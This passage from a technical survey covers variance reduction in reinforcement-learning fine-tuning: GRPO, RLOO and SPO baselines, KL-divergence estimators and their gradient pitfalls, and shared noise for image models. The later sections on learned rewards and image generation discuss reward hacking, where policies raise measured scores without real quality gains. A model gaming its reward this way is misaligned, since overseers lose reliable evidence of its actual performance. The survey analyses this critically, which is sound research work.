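| REINFORCE, running average of all rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat REINFORCE with a running-average baseline in every column, but it also generated more rollouts per prompt, which could also explain the improvement. The PPO result for Llama looks like a failed run, since its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four rollouts.

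Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, became the most widely used method of this family after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Its baseline is the mean reward of the whole group, including the rollout's own reward. Since

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big),$$

the average gradient is $(G-1)/G$ times the exact one. With two rollouts in the example, the estimate is 0 or 0.25 and averages 0.125. With eight rollouts the gradient is 12.5% too short but points the right way on average, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. GRPO as first published also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the objective.

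### One running estimate per prompt

When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, both group baselines give a gradient of zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) describes this as wasted computation. In the paper's GRPO run on mathematics problems, the share of rollouts in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. Groups also slow training when rollouts vary in length, because training has to wait for the slowest rollout.

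SPO generates one rollout per prompt and tracks how often the policy has solved that prompt before. For rewards of 0 and 1, it keeps two running totals, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, and uses $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ as the baseline. Before adding a new result, it multiplies both totals by a factor between 0.875 and 0.96. The factor is lower when the policy has changed more since its last attempt at the prompt, so old results count for less.

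For example, totals of 6 and 2 give a baseline of 0.75. If the next rollout succeeds, its gradient weight is $1-0.75=0.25$. SPO then multiplies both totals by a factor of 0.875 and adds 1 to the first, which gives totals of 6.25 and 1.75 and a baseline of 0.78 for the next attempt. SPO updates the totals only after computing the gradient weight, so the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout it is subtracted from and the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

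The running estimate reduced the variance of the reward signal by nearly 50% compared with raw rewards. This suggests that about half of the variance in raw rewards came from some problems being easier than others. When Xu and Ding removed the baseline, accuracy on competition problems fell sharply.

The comparison with GRPO is less clear. With Qwen3-8B and a majority vote over 32 answers, SPO scored 63.8% on five mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 60.4%. Without voting, their average accuracy was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. SPO also rescales rewards across the whole batch and samples uncertain prompts more often, so even the gain under voting may not come from the baseline.

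In theory, SPO's baseline should have only a small advantage over GRPO's. Xu and Ding give GRPO an extra variance factor of $1+1/G$, which would be right for a baseline computed from $G$ separate rollouts. Leave-one-out uses only $G-1$, so its factor is $1+1/(G-1)$, or 1.14 for groups of eight. GRPO has the same factor once its gradient is scaled back to full length. Xu and Ding's formula gives SPO a factor between about 1.04 and 1.11. Groups with equal rewards do not bias the leave-one-out estimate. In the two-response example, the doubled gradient when rewards differ offsets the zero gradient when they match.

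### The variance-minimising baseline

All these baselines aim at the mean reward for the prompt, but the mean is not always the best choice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, derive the best constant for a prompt. Let $S=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The variance of the gradient estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2\big]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2 .$$

Only the first term depends on $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

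$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\big]}=\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,\|S\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}[\|S\|^2]}.$$

The baseline $b$ that minimizes variance is an average of the rewards, weighting each rollout by its squared gradient norm. The same difference $R-b$ adds more variance when it multiplies a larger gradient, so the baseline needs to be closer to the rewards of rollouts with large gradients. It equals the mean reward only if reward and squared gradient norm are uncorrelated.

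Consider a policy that answers a question correctly 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets 0. With one logit, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.1 for the correct answer and −0.9 for the wrong one. The mean reward is 0.9, but

$$b^*=\frac{0.9\times0.01\times1}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81}=0.1 .$$

With this baseline, the gradient is 0.09 for either answer, so there is no noise. With the mean reward as the baseline, the variance is 0.058, which is 64 times the variance with no baseline. It is this high because the log-probability gradient of the rare wrong answer is nine times as long as that of the correct one, and the wrong answer's reward of 0 is far from the baseline of 0.9.

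The best baseline changes when training reuses rollouts from an earlier version of the policy, each weighted by the ratio $w$ of its new probability to its old one. If gradient norms are equal, the best baseline is $\mathbb{E}[Rw^2]/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives for GRPO. Suppose half the stored rollouts succeeded, with a reward of 1 and a weight of 1.6, and the rest failed, with a reward of 0 and a weight of 0.4. The current policy's mean reward is 0.8, but the best baseline is 0.94. A KL penalty in the reward also shifts the best baseline if the penalty is correlated with gradient size, and *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a baseline that includes this effect.

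### The Optimal Token Baseline

Using $b^*$ directly would require a separate backward pass through the network for each rollout to measure its gradient. It would also give every token in a rollout the same baseline. The Optimal Token Baseline avoids both by keeping a running weight for each rollout,

$$W_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\hat w_j,$$

where $\hat w_j$ approximates the squared gradient norm of token $j$. When the reward arrives only at the end, the baseline at token $t$ is the average reward of the group, weighted by $W_t$. Suppose a successful rollout has a running weight of 1 at some token and a failed one has a weight of 3. The baseline there is 0.25, so the success gets an advantage (reward minus baseline) of 0.75 and the failure gets −0.25. If the weights are equal later on, the baseline becomes 0.5.

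For the weights, Li and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the network's output scores instead of all its parameters:

$$\hat w_j=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_j)+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The model computes these probabilities in an ordinary forward pass. If it gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, choosing the likely token adds 0.0002 to the running weight, and choosing the unlikely one adds 1.96. This approximation is proportional to the true gradient norm for the network's last layer. Extending it to the other layers is an assumption.

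The experiments used groups of 16 rollouts on mathematics problems that a program could grade. The table shows each method's best scores during training of Qwen3-8B-Base. "Whole-rollout optimum" means $b^*$ with the same forward-pass approximation.

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 90.5 |
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 90.6 |
| Average weighted by answer length | 27.3 | 35.3 | 93.3 |
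| Whole-rollout optimum | 30.1 | 33.1 | 90.8 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 93.4 |

Training with the other methods eventually collapsed, with a surge in the gradient norm, while the Optimal Token Baseline kept the norm steady. With four rollouts per prompt, it also matched the performance of groups of 32. This cut the total number of generated tokens by 66.03% for ordinary problem solving and by 68.32% when the model could run Python code. Using an eighth as many rollouts per prompt would have cut tokens by 87.5% over the same number of steps, so the smaller groups probably needed more steps to reach the same performance.

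Calling the baseline "optimal" is an overstatement. The exact optimum for each token includes inner products between gradients at different positions, which require too much computation. Li and colleagues replace them by assuming that these gradients tend to point in similar directions, but token gradients within a rollout are uncorrelated, so the inner products average zero. The derivation also assumes that later tokens add about the same weight to every rollout in a group.

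The gradient estimate is also biased, especially in small groups, because each rollout contributes to its own baseline. This multiplies the rollout's leave-one-out advantage by 1 minus its share of the group's total weight. In GRPO this factor is the same for every rollout, so it shortens the average gradient without changing its direction. Here the factor is smaller for rollouts with large gradients, so it can also change the direction. Li and colleagues call the bias negligible because it shrinks as $1/N$ for a group of $N$ rollouts, but with four rollouts it could be substantial. Some of the stability may therefore come from damping the noisiest rollouts, which a true control variate would not do. Leaving each rollout out of its own weighted average would remove the bias and show how much the damping contributes to stability.

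### GRPO's gradient as an average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of rollouts for a prompt. Each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(S_i-S_j)(R_i-R_j).$$

The direction is a difference between two log-probability gradients, as in DPO, and the reward contrast takes the place of the human label. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic, and a standard method splits its error into uncorrelated parts. For $P$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, obtain the exact mean squared error:

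$$\frac{c_1}{P}+\frac{c_2}{PG}+\frac{c_3}{PG(G-1)}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the exact gradient differs between prompts. The constant $c_2$ measures the rollout noise that would remain even if the baseline were each prompt's true mean reward. The last term, which contains $c_3$, is the variance added by estimating that mean from a few other rollouts. In the example with rewards 10 and 11, $c_2$ is zero because a baseline of 10.5 removes all the noise, and $c_3$ is 0.125. With two rollouts, the variance is therefore 0.0625, all of it from estimating the baseline.

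The last term shrinks quickly as groups grow. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 arithmetic questions with small Qwen models. With eight rollouts, the error was already close to that of a baseline set to the true mean, and with 32 or 64 it was almost the same. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every setting, so the policy that answers correctly 90% of the time is an extreme case. They also show that no other prompt-level baseline can beat the mean for large groups, but this result assumes that reward and squared gradient norm are uncorrelated. The Optimal Token Baseline drops that assumption.

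### Group size at a fixed budget

Suppose training can afford $N=PG$ rollouts per step. The error becomes

$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big).$$

Larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, which increases the first term, but they make the baseline more accurate, which reduces the last. The best compromise is

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

Gong and colleagues measured the constants partway through training, using only the last four blocks of each network. The best group sizes below follow from the ratios of these constants.

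| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size |
|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.2 | 6.3 |
| Prime factorisation | 40.9 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 290.9 | 18.1 |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507.3 | 23.5 |

On every task, $c_2$ was about as large as $c_3$, which makes the exact group size less important on the two mathematics datasets. For GSM8K, the formula gives an error 4% above the minimum with groups of eight, 10% above it with groups of 64, and 73% above it with groups of two. Group size matters much more for base conversion, where groups of 64 would have about five times the minimum error.

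The accuracy of the final models follows this only loosely. Training on GSM8K with a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues got the highest accuracy with 32 rollouts per prompt for most training lengths, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant over five runs.

Gong and colleagues adjust the group size during training, usually every 50 steps, using a separate pilot sample to estimate $c_1$ and $c_3$. Because $c_1$ is small, an unbiased estimate of it can be negative, which would suggest making the groups as large as possible. They therefore add a penalty for uncertainty that discourages very large groups. On GSM8K and the synthetic tasks, this method generally gave higher accuracy than any fixed size over five runs, but training took 7–10% longer.

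Their test on ten harder mathematics benchmarks is less convincing. The adaptive method averaged 45.1%, and the best fixed group size, 64, averaged 44.5%. Fixed groups of 16 averaged 44.2%, but groups of 32 averaged only 41.4%. The theory predicts a smooth curve with a single optimum, so this dip suggests that chance differences between runs were larger than the adaptive method's lead.

### Rewards from a learned preference model

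The win rates for RLOO come from reward models trained on human comparisons. The experiments on SPO, the Optimal Token Baseline and group size used tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Group baselines are also common with learned rewards. *BiasGRPO* (2026) uses groups of four to reduce social bias in a model's text, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats GRPO with a learned reward model as the standard form of RLHF, then adds a correction.

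The unbiasedness argument and the three-term error formula hold for any fixed reward function, but the measured ratios may be quite different for learned rewards. Checkable rewards are often exactly equal across a group, but a learned reward model rarely gives two different answers the same score. Even if people would consider all the answers equally good, small differences in score still push the policy towards some of them. SPO can handle such scores by keeping a running average of rewards, but this only helps with prompts that come up repeatedly.

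The more serious difference is that a learned reward can be wrong. Lambert describes it as at best a proxy for what people want. Write the learned reward as $r+e$, where $r$ is the true reward and $e$ the error. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the average gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big],$$

whatever the baseline. If the reward model is too generous by the same amount to every answer to a prompt, the second term is zero. If it favours particular answers, such as long ones, the second term remains, and no baseline can remove it.

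Suppose the reward model scores response A at 12 instead of 10, while B still gets 11. With a baseline of 11.5, the gradient is −0.25 whichever response the policy samples. Its variance is zero, but every step makes B, the better response, less likely.

Ahmadian and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the reward model's scores and found that RLOO lost much less reward than a method that trains only on the highest-scoring rollout. Such noise averages out over many rollouts, unlike a reward model's consistent bias toward wrong answers. The researchers did not study whether RLOO would lead the policy to exploit such a bias.

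## Estimating the penalty for leaving the reference model

Baselines reduce the noise from the reward, but the KL penalty is noisy too. The exact divergence $K$ is an average over every text the policy could write, so training code has to estimate it from samples.

The simplest estimate, called k1, averages the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts sampled from the policy. It is unbiased. However, $K$ is never negative, while the log-ratio is negative for any text that is more likely under the reference model than under the policy.

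Consider film reviews of a single word, with a vocabulary of three words. Training has made the policy more positive than the reference model.

| Word | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 | 1.61 |

The exact divergence is 0.28, but a single draw of k1 has a standard deviation of 0.64, and one draw in ten gives −1.39. A negative draw is harmless in a policy gradient, where only the average matters, but it is useless as a measure of how far the policy has moved.

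### Schulman's control variate

The last column of the table shows k3, an estimator that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, made popular. It adds the control variate $C=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1$ to k1. The mean of $C$ over the policy's outputs is $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-1=0$, so $\text{k1}+\alpha C$ is unbiased for any fixed coefficient $\alpha$. Schulman set $\alpha=1$, which gives

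$$\text{k3}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

This is never negative, because $\log r\le r-1$ for every positive $r$.

Although k3 is never negative, it can have a higher variance than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that the covariance of k1 and $C$ is $-J$, where $J$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. By the variance formula for control variates, the best coefficient is therefore $\alpha^*=J/\operatorname{Var}(C)$, and $\alpha=1$ reduces the variance only if $\operatorname{Var}(C)<2J$. The example meets this condition, and k3 has about half the variance of k1 (0.21 against 0.40). But if further training lowers the policy's probability of "bad" to 0.01 and raises that of "fine" to 0.39, drawing "bad" gives a k3 of 35. The variance of k3 is then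 12.3, against 0.22 for k1. The best coefficient, 0.11, would have reduced it to 0.04.

The variance can even be infinite, since $\operatorname{Var}(C)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^2/\pi_\theta(y)-1$. Suppose the two models differ only in when they stop. After each token, the policy continues with probability 0.8 and the reference model with probability 0.9. Each extra token multiplies the terms of this sum by $0.81/0.8$, which is greater than 1, so the sum diverges, while k1 has a variance of only 0.28. Training code usually computes k3 for each token and sums the results, so the ratios are much less extreme than for whole texts.

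### Summing over the next token

Amini and colleagues apply Rao–Blackwellisation instead. The log-ratio of a text is a sum over its tokens. For each position, their estimator keeps the sampled prefix $y_{<n}$ and replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token by its exact average over the vocabulary:

$$\hat K_{\text{RB}}=\sum_n\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<n})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<n})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<n})}.$$

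The inner sum is a KL divergence, so the estimate cannot be negative. For the one-word reviews, the estimate is always $0.6\times0.69+0.3\times0-0.1\times1.39=0.28$, so it has no noise.

For longer texts, the estimate is still somewhat noisy because the prefix is random. Suppose each review has two words. After "good", each model chooses the second word with the same probabilities it used for the first, and after "fine" or "bad", the two models assign identical probabilities to the second word. The estimate is then 0.55 if the first word is "good" and 0.28 otherwise, which averages to the exact divergence of 0.44. Its variance is 0.018, compared with 0.80 for k1.

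The Rao–Blackwellised estimate can have a higher variance than k1, although Amini and colleagues state that it cannot. The variance at each position cannot rise, but the covariances between positions can. Suppose the policy starts with "good" or "bad" equally often, and the reference model does so with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The policy's second word is certain, and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.25 after "good" and 1 after "bad". Both texts have a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model, so k1 is always 0.92, the exact value. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 1.61 after "good" and 0.22 after "bad". Their proof wrongly replaces a sum over independently drawn texts with a sum along one text, and the proof for their gradient estimator takes the same step. The example is contrived so that the variation in k1 cancels exactly between positions,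 and in their measurements the variance did fall.

The extra computation is small because the sum adds one operation per vocabulary entry to a final layer that already needs hundreds or thousands per entry. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives this computation as one reason RLHF software has not adopted the method, along with inertia and baselines that already work well enough.

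Memory is probably the bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per number, one model's probabilities for a 1,000-token answer take 200 megabytes, compared with 2 kilobytes for the sampled tokens alone. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) reduces memory use by summing exactly over only the $k$ most likely tokens and sampling one token to represent the rest. This estimate is unbiased for any $k$. In the paper's synthetic tests, it always had a lower gradient error than pure sampling. When there were few samples, though, leaving out the remaining tokens worked better, because the small bias this introduced mattered less than the noise from sampling them.

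### A good value can have the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, and an accurate estimate of the value does not guarantee an accurate gradient. If $k(y)$ is an unbiased estimator of $K$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta K=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term arises because the policy determines which texts are sampled. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled texts as fixed, so code that puts $k$ in the loss and differentiates it computes only the first term, while code that subtracts $k$ from the reward computes only the second.

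Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating k1 gives $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating k3 gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. All of this gradient comes from the control variate, which was meant to affect only the noise. An older estimator, k2, is half the squared log-ratio. Its value is biased, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient.

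Penalizing the swapped divergence changes the best policy. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.2$. The best policy under the intended penalty chooses the better response 99.3% of the time, compared with 91% under the swapped penalty. More rollouts would not close this gap. In a test with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with the differentiated k3 converged to the best policy under the swapped penalty.

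Code that differentiates KL estimates has appeared in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four versions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Implementation | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 subtracted from the reward | correct | stable |
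| k1 differentiated in the loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
| k3 subtracted from the reward | correct gradient minus the swapped one | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 differentiated in the loss (GRPO) | swapped, token by token | stable |

The third row suggests why those runs collapsed. Near the reference model, the two divergences are almost equal, so their gradients cancel and the penalty has little effect. Further away, the penalty can push the policy even further from the reference model. In the example where the policy has lowered the probability of "bad" to 0.01, this penalty lowers it even more.

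Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than differentiating k3, the other stable version. With Qwen and $\beta=0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. However, Shah and colleagues compared the two at equal $\beta$, which does not make the penalties equally strong. Larger $\beta$ hurt both versions, and training without any penalty did best in a separate coding experiment. Part of k1's advantage may therefore come from a weaker penalty.

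The effect of the swap also depends on how far the policy is from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and the policy stayed close to the reference, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, and these two started much further apart. In that case, differentiating k3 did little to reduce the divergence, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

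### Repairs, and the effect on later tokens

Several recent systems correct the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the rollout was generated. Differentiating this product gives both terms of the product rule, and the ratio also corrects for rollouts from an older policy. The report attributes noisy updates on tokens that the policy now rarely produces to the original version. For "bad" at 0.01, the weight in the k3 gradient is 40, while the log-ratio in the correct gradient has magnitude 3.7. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) says that the training library verl has an option that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* also found k2 stable and k3 unstable, using ELBO differences in place of log-ratios.

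These repairs work one token at a time, so they leave out a token's effect on later ones. In the two-word reviews, choosing "good" first leads to a further divergence of 0.28 at the second word. Differentiating $\hat K_{\text{RB}}$ directly would miss this too. Write $K_n$ for the exact divergence at position $n$. The full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta K=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n\big(\nabla_\theta K_n+K_n\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{<n}\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

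and the gradient estimator of Amini and colleagues includes both parts. The second part makes prefixes less likely if they lead to large divergences.

Researchers disagree about whether to include the later tokens. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster with the full gradient, and faster still with a leave-one-out baseline. Zhang and Ba argue for leaving the later tokens out when training models to reason, because the texts are long and the rewards reliable. These positions are compatible, since Tang and Munos measured the divergence itself and Zhang and Ba wanted accuracy on tasks. However, the token-level version reduces noise by no longer following the gradient of the stated RLHF objective.

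### The sentiment experiment

Amini and colleagues tested their estimator on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reference model was a version trained on film reviews, and the goal of fine-tuning was to make the reviews positive. They first fine-tuned a policy with DPO and estimated its divergence from the reference model on 512 prompts, using 4,000 samples for each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, aggregated over the prompts.

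| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, best coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole texts | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

With one sample, Rao–Blackwellisation roughly halved the variance. The standard deviation of k3 was 16 times that of k1. Its mean was also too low, which Amini and colleagues attributed to numerical instability. A simpler possible cause is that the samples missed a few rare negative reviews. The control variate is enormous for those reviews and close to −1 for most texts, so a sample without them gives an estimate that is too low by almost 1.

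They then trained five policies with each estimator, using RLOO with two rollouts per prompt and a sentiment classifier's output as the reward. The k1 runs varied widely in reward and divergence, while the Rao–Blackwellised runs all reached high reward at a moderate divergence. Reducing noise in the penalty thus made the final policy more predictable.

To compare the trade-offs, they trained 18 models with each estimator at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and looked at the reward–KL frontier, the points that no other point beats on both reward and divergence. Rao–Blackwellised training supplied 76% of the points on the frontier, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5. If the estimators were equally good, each would supply about half. These are percentages of the points on the frontier, not of the models trained. The frontier probably includes several checkpoints from each run, because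 if each model contributed a single point, no whole numbers of models up to 18 per estimator would give both percentages. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the permutation test used to report statistical significance may rest on less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

Both estimators have the same average gradient, and the optimal policy under the objective was the same throughout, so the better trade-off came from how training progressed over a limited number of noisy steps. Using two rollouts per prompt also leaves a lot of noise to remove, and larger groups would leave less. The classifier scored only whether a review sounded positive. A policy could raise that score with repetitive praise, and no human readers judged the reviews, so a policy's place on this frontier is little evidence of which texts people would prefer. Nobody appears to have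 repeated the comparison with a large model and a reward learned from human preferences.

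## Sharing randomness between rollouts

Two rollouts for the same prompt can earn different rewards because the policy made different choices or because one rollout was luckier. An agent may fail because a tool broke during its attempt, and an image may look better because it started from more favorable random noise. If all rollouts in a group share this randomness, the differences in their rewards depend more on what the policy did.

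Sharing randomness between rollouts means applying common random numbers within a group of rollouts. Training code can do this wherever it controls the source of the randomness, such as the starting noise of an image generator or the random failures in a simulator. An ordinary chat model with a frozen reward model has no such randomness to share, because the only randomness is in the policy's choice of tokens.

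### The part of the variance that cancels

Let $\omega$ stand for the random draws that the policy does not control, and let $m(\omega)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\omega]$ be the average reward for a given draw. For one prompt, the law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}\big(m(\omega)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid\omega)\big].$$

The first term is luck. The second comes from the policy's choices, including how well they happen to suit the draw.

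With separate draws, the difference between two rewards has variance $2\operatorname{Var}(R)$. With a shared draw, the two rollouts are independent once $\omega$ is fixed, so the covariance of their rewards is $\operatorname{Var}(m(\omega))$. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_1-R_2)=2\operatorname{Var}(R)-2\operatorname{Var}\big(m(\omega)\big)=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid\omega)\big].$$

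Suppose an image generator has two equally likely starting noises. Images from the first earn a reward of 7 or 9, and images from the second earn 3 or 5, with equal probability. The luck of the starting noise then contributes 4 to the reward variance, and the policy's choices contribute 1. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calls the fraction due to luck the luck share, which is 80% here. The contrast between two images' rewards has a variance of 10 if their starting noises are drawn separately and 2 if they share one. When the starting noises differ, the image from the better one always earns more, however well the policy denoised each image.

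Sharing the randomness $\omega$ between rollouts does not bias the leave-one-out gradient. A rollout's baseline now depends on the same $\omega$ as the rollout, but $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ still averages to zero for every fixed $\omega$, so the baseline adds nothing to the average gradient. This exact result does not cover versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation, because sharing changes that deviation too. In Diffusion-DPO, by contrast, sharing noise between winner and loser changes the loss.

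### When the gradient gets noisier

When all rollouts in a group share a random draw, a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each uses only $B$ draws instead of $BG$. Each combination of prompt and draw in effect becomes a separate prompt, so the drawback of concentrating rollouts on few prompts also applies to draws.

Sakib gives an example in which this penalty dominates. A policy with one parameter picks the right answer half the time, and the grader marks 10% of right answers as wrong. In each group of eight rollouts, grading errors either occur independently or affect every right answer at once.

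| | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward contrast | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Variance of the gradient | 0.0026 | 0.0058 |

Sharing lowers the variance of the contrast by 9% but multiplies the variance of the gradient by 2.2. The gradient's variance rises because one group in ten loses all its rewards and gets a gradient of zero, while the other groups have a gradient of about 0.22. With separate errors, many groups each lose a little of their gradient, and these losses partly average out.

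For errors of this kind, Sakib derives the exact condition under which sharing helps. Let $g$ be the group's gradient without grading errors (with the group mean as baseline), $S_i$ the log-probability gradient of rollout $i$, and $\bar S$ the group's average. Sharing lowers the gradient's variance if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2<\frac{1}{G^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\text{ correct}}\|S_i-\bar S\|^2 .$$

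In the example, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.014. With only one parameter, all the correct rollouts push it in the same direction, which makes $g$ large. If the log-probability gradients are orthogonal and have equal length, sharing helps every group with at least two correct rollouts.

Sharing also cannot hurt a group in which every rollout is correct. Without grading errors, the gradient for such a group is zero, but separate errors can give the rollouts different rewards. With eight correct rollouts and a 10% error rate, this happens 57% of the time. If the grader wrongly fails just one of the eight, GRPO's normalisation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.47, so training strongly discourages a correct answer.

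### Shared starting noise for images and videos

Rectified-flow models normally turn noise into an image without further randomness. Reinforcement learning needs the policy to make random choices, so the training code adds fresh noise at the denoising steps. Each step then has a known probability, which the policy gradient can raise or lower. The policy does not choose the starting noise, so any effect that noise has on the reward is due to chance.

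Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, adapted GRPO to image and video models in this way and gave all the samples for a prompt the same starting noise. They report that different starting noises always led to reward hacking in video generation, including unstable training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Their evidence is a picture comparison for one prompt, a splash of water in a glass, with no measurements or count of runs. This is a useful practitioner's observation, but it does not establish how often the problem occurs or what causes it.

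Shared starting noise did not prevent reward hacking in Xue and colleagues' image experiments. When they trained FLUX on HPS alone, its HPS score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its CLIP score fell from 0.405 to 0.376. Its score on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. They describe images from such training as "oily". They remedied the drops in score by adding the CLIP score as a second reward, which raised both CLIP and GenEval scores above their starting values.

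Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, also share the starting noise. Their method adds noise at only four of the 25 denoising steps, in a window that moves from the noisiest steps towards the cleaner ones as training proceeds. The twelve images for a prompt therefore differ only through the draws inside that window. They ran the comparison that DanceGRPO lacks, on FLUX:

| | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
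|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.088 |
| Separate starting noise | 0.342 | 0.228 | 1.448 |
| Shared starting noise | 0.367 | 0.237 | 1.629 |

Li and colleagues conclude that sharing noise mitigates reward hacking, but the three scores they report were almost certainly the training rewards, which hacking would also raise. The description of the ablation does not name its rewards, but its shared-noise scores exactly match those of another run in the paper that used these three as its rewards. The table therefore provides no evidence about hacking. It is good evidence that shared noise helps the policy raise its training rewards, although it gives only one figure per condition and no spread between runs. Many of the paper's other tables include a fourth preference model, Unified Reward, as an additional measure, but this one does not.

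MixGRPO's policies still hacked their rewards late in training. To counter this, Li and colleagues used the trained model for the first 80% of the denoising steps and the original model for the rest. Compared with using the trained model throughout, this lowered HPS slightly, from 0.369 to 0.366, but raised Unified Reward from 3.378 to 3.411. If Unified Reward was not a training reward in that run, as seems likely, then using the trained model for the last 20% of steps improved HPS, which it was trained on, at the expense of a score it was not trained on.

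When all images in a group share the same starting noise, the strength of the noise added during denoising matters more, because it is the only source of differences between them. Xue and colleagues found that weaker added noise clearly hurt training on FLUX, while noise above their chosen level sometimes left the finished images grainy.

### Branching rollouts

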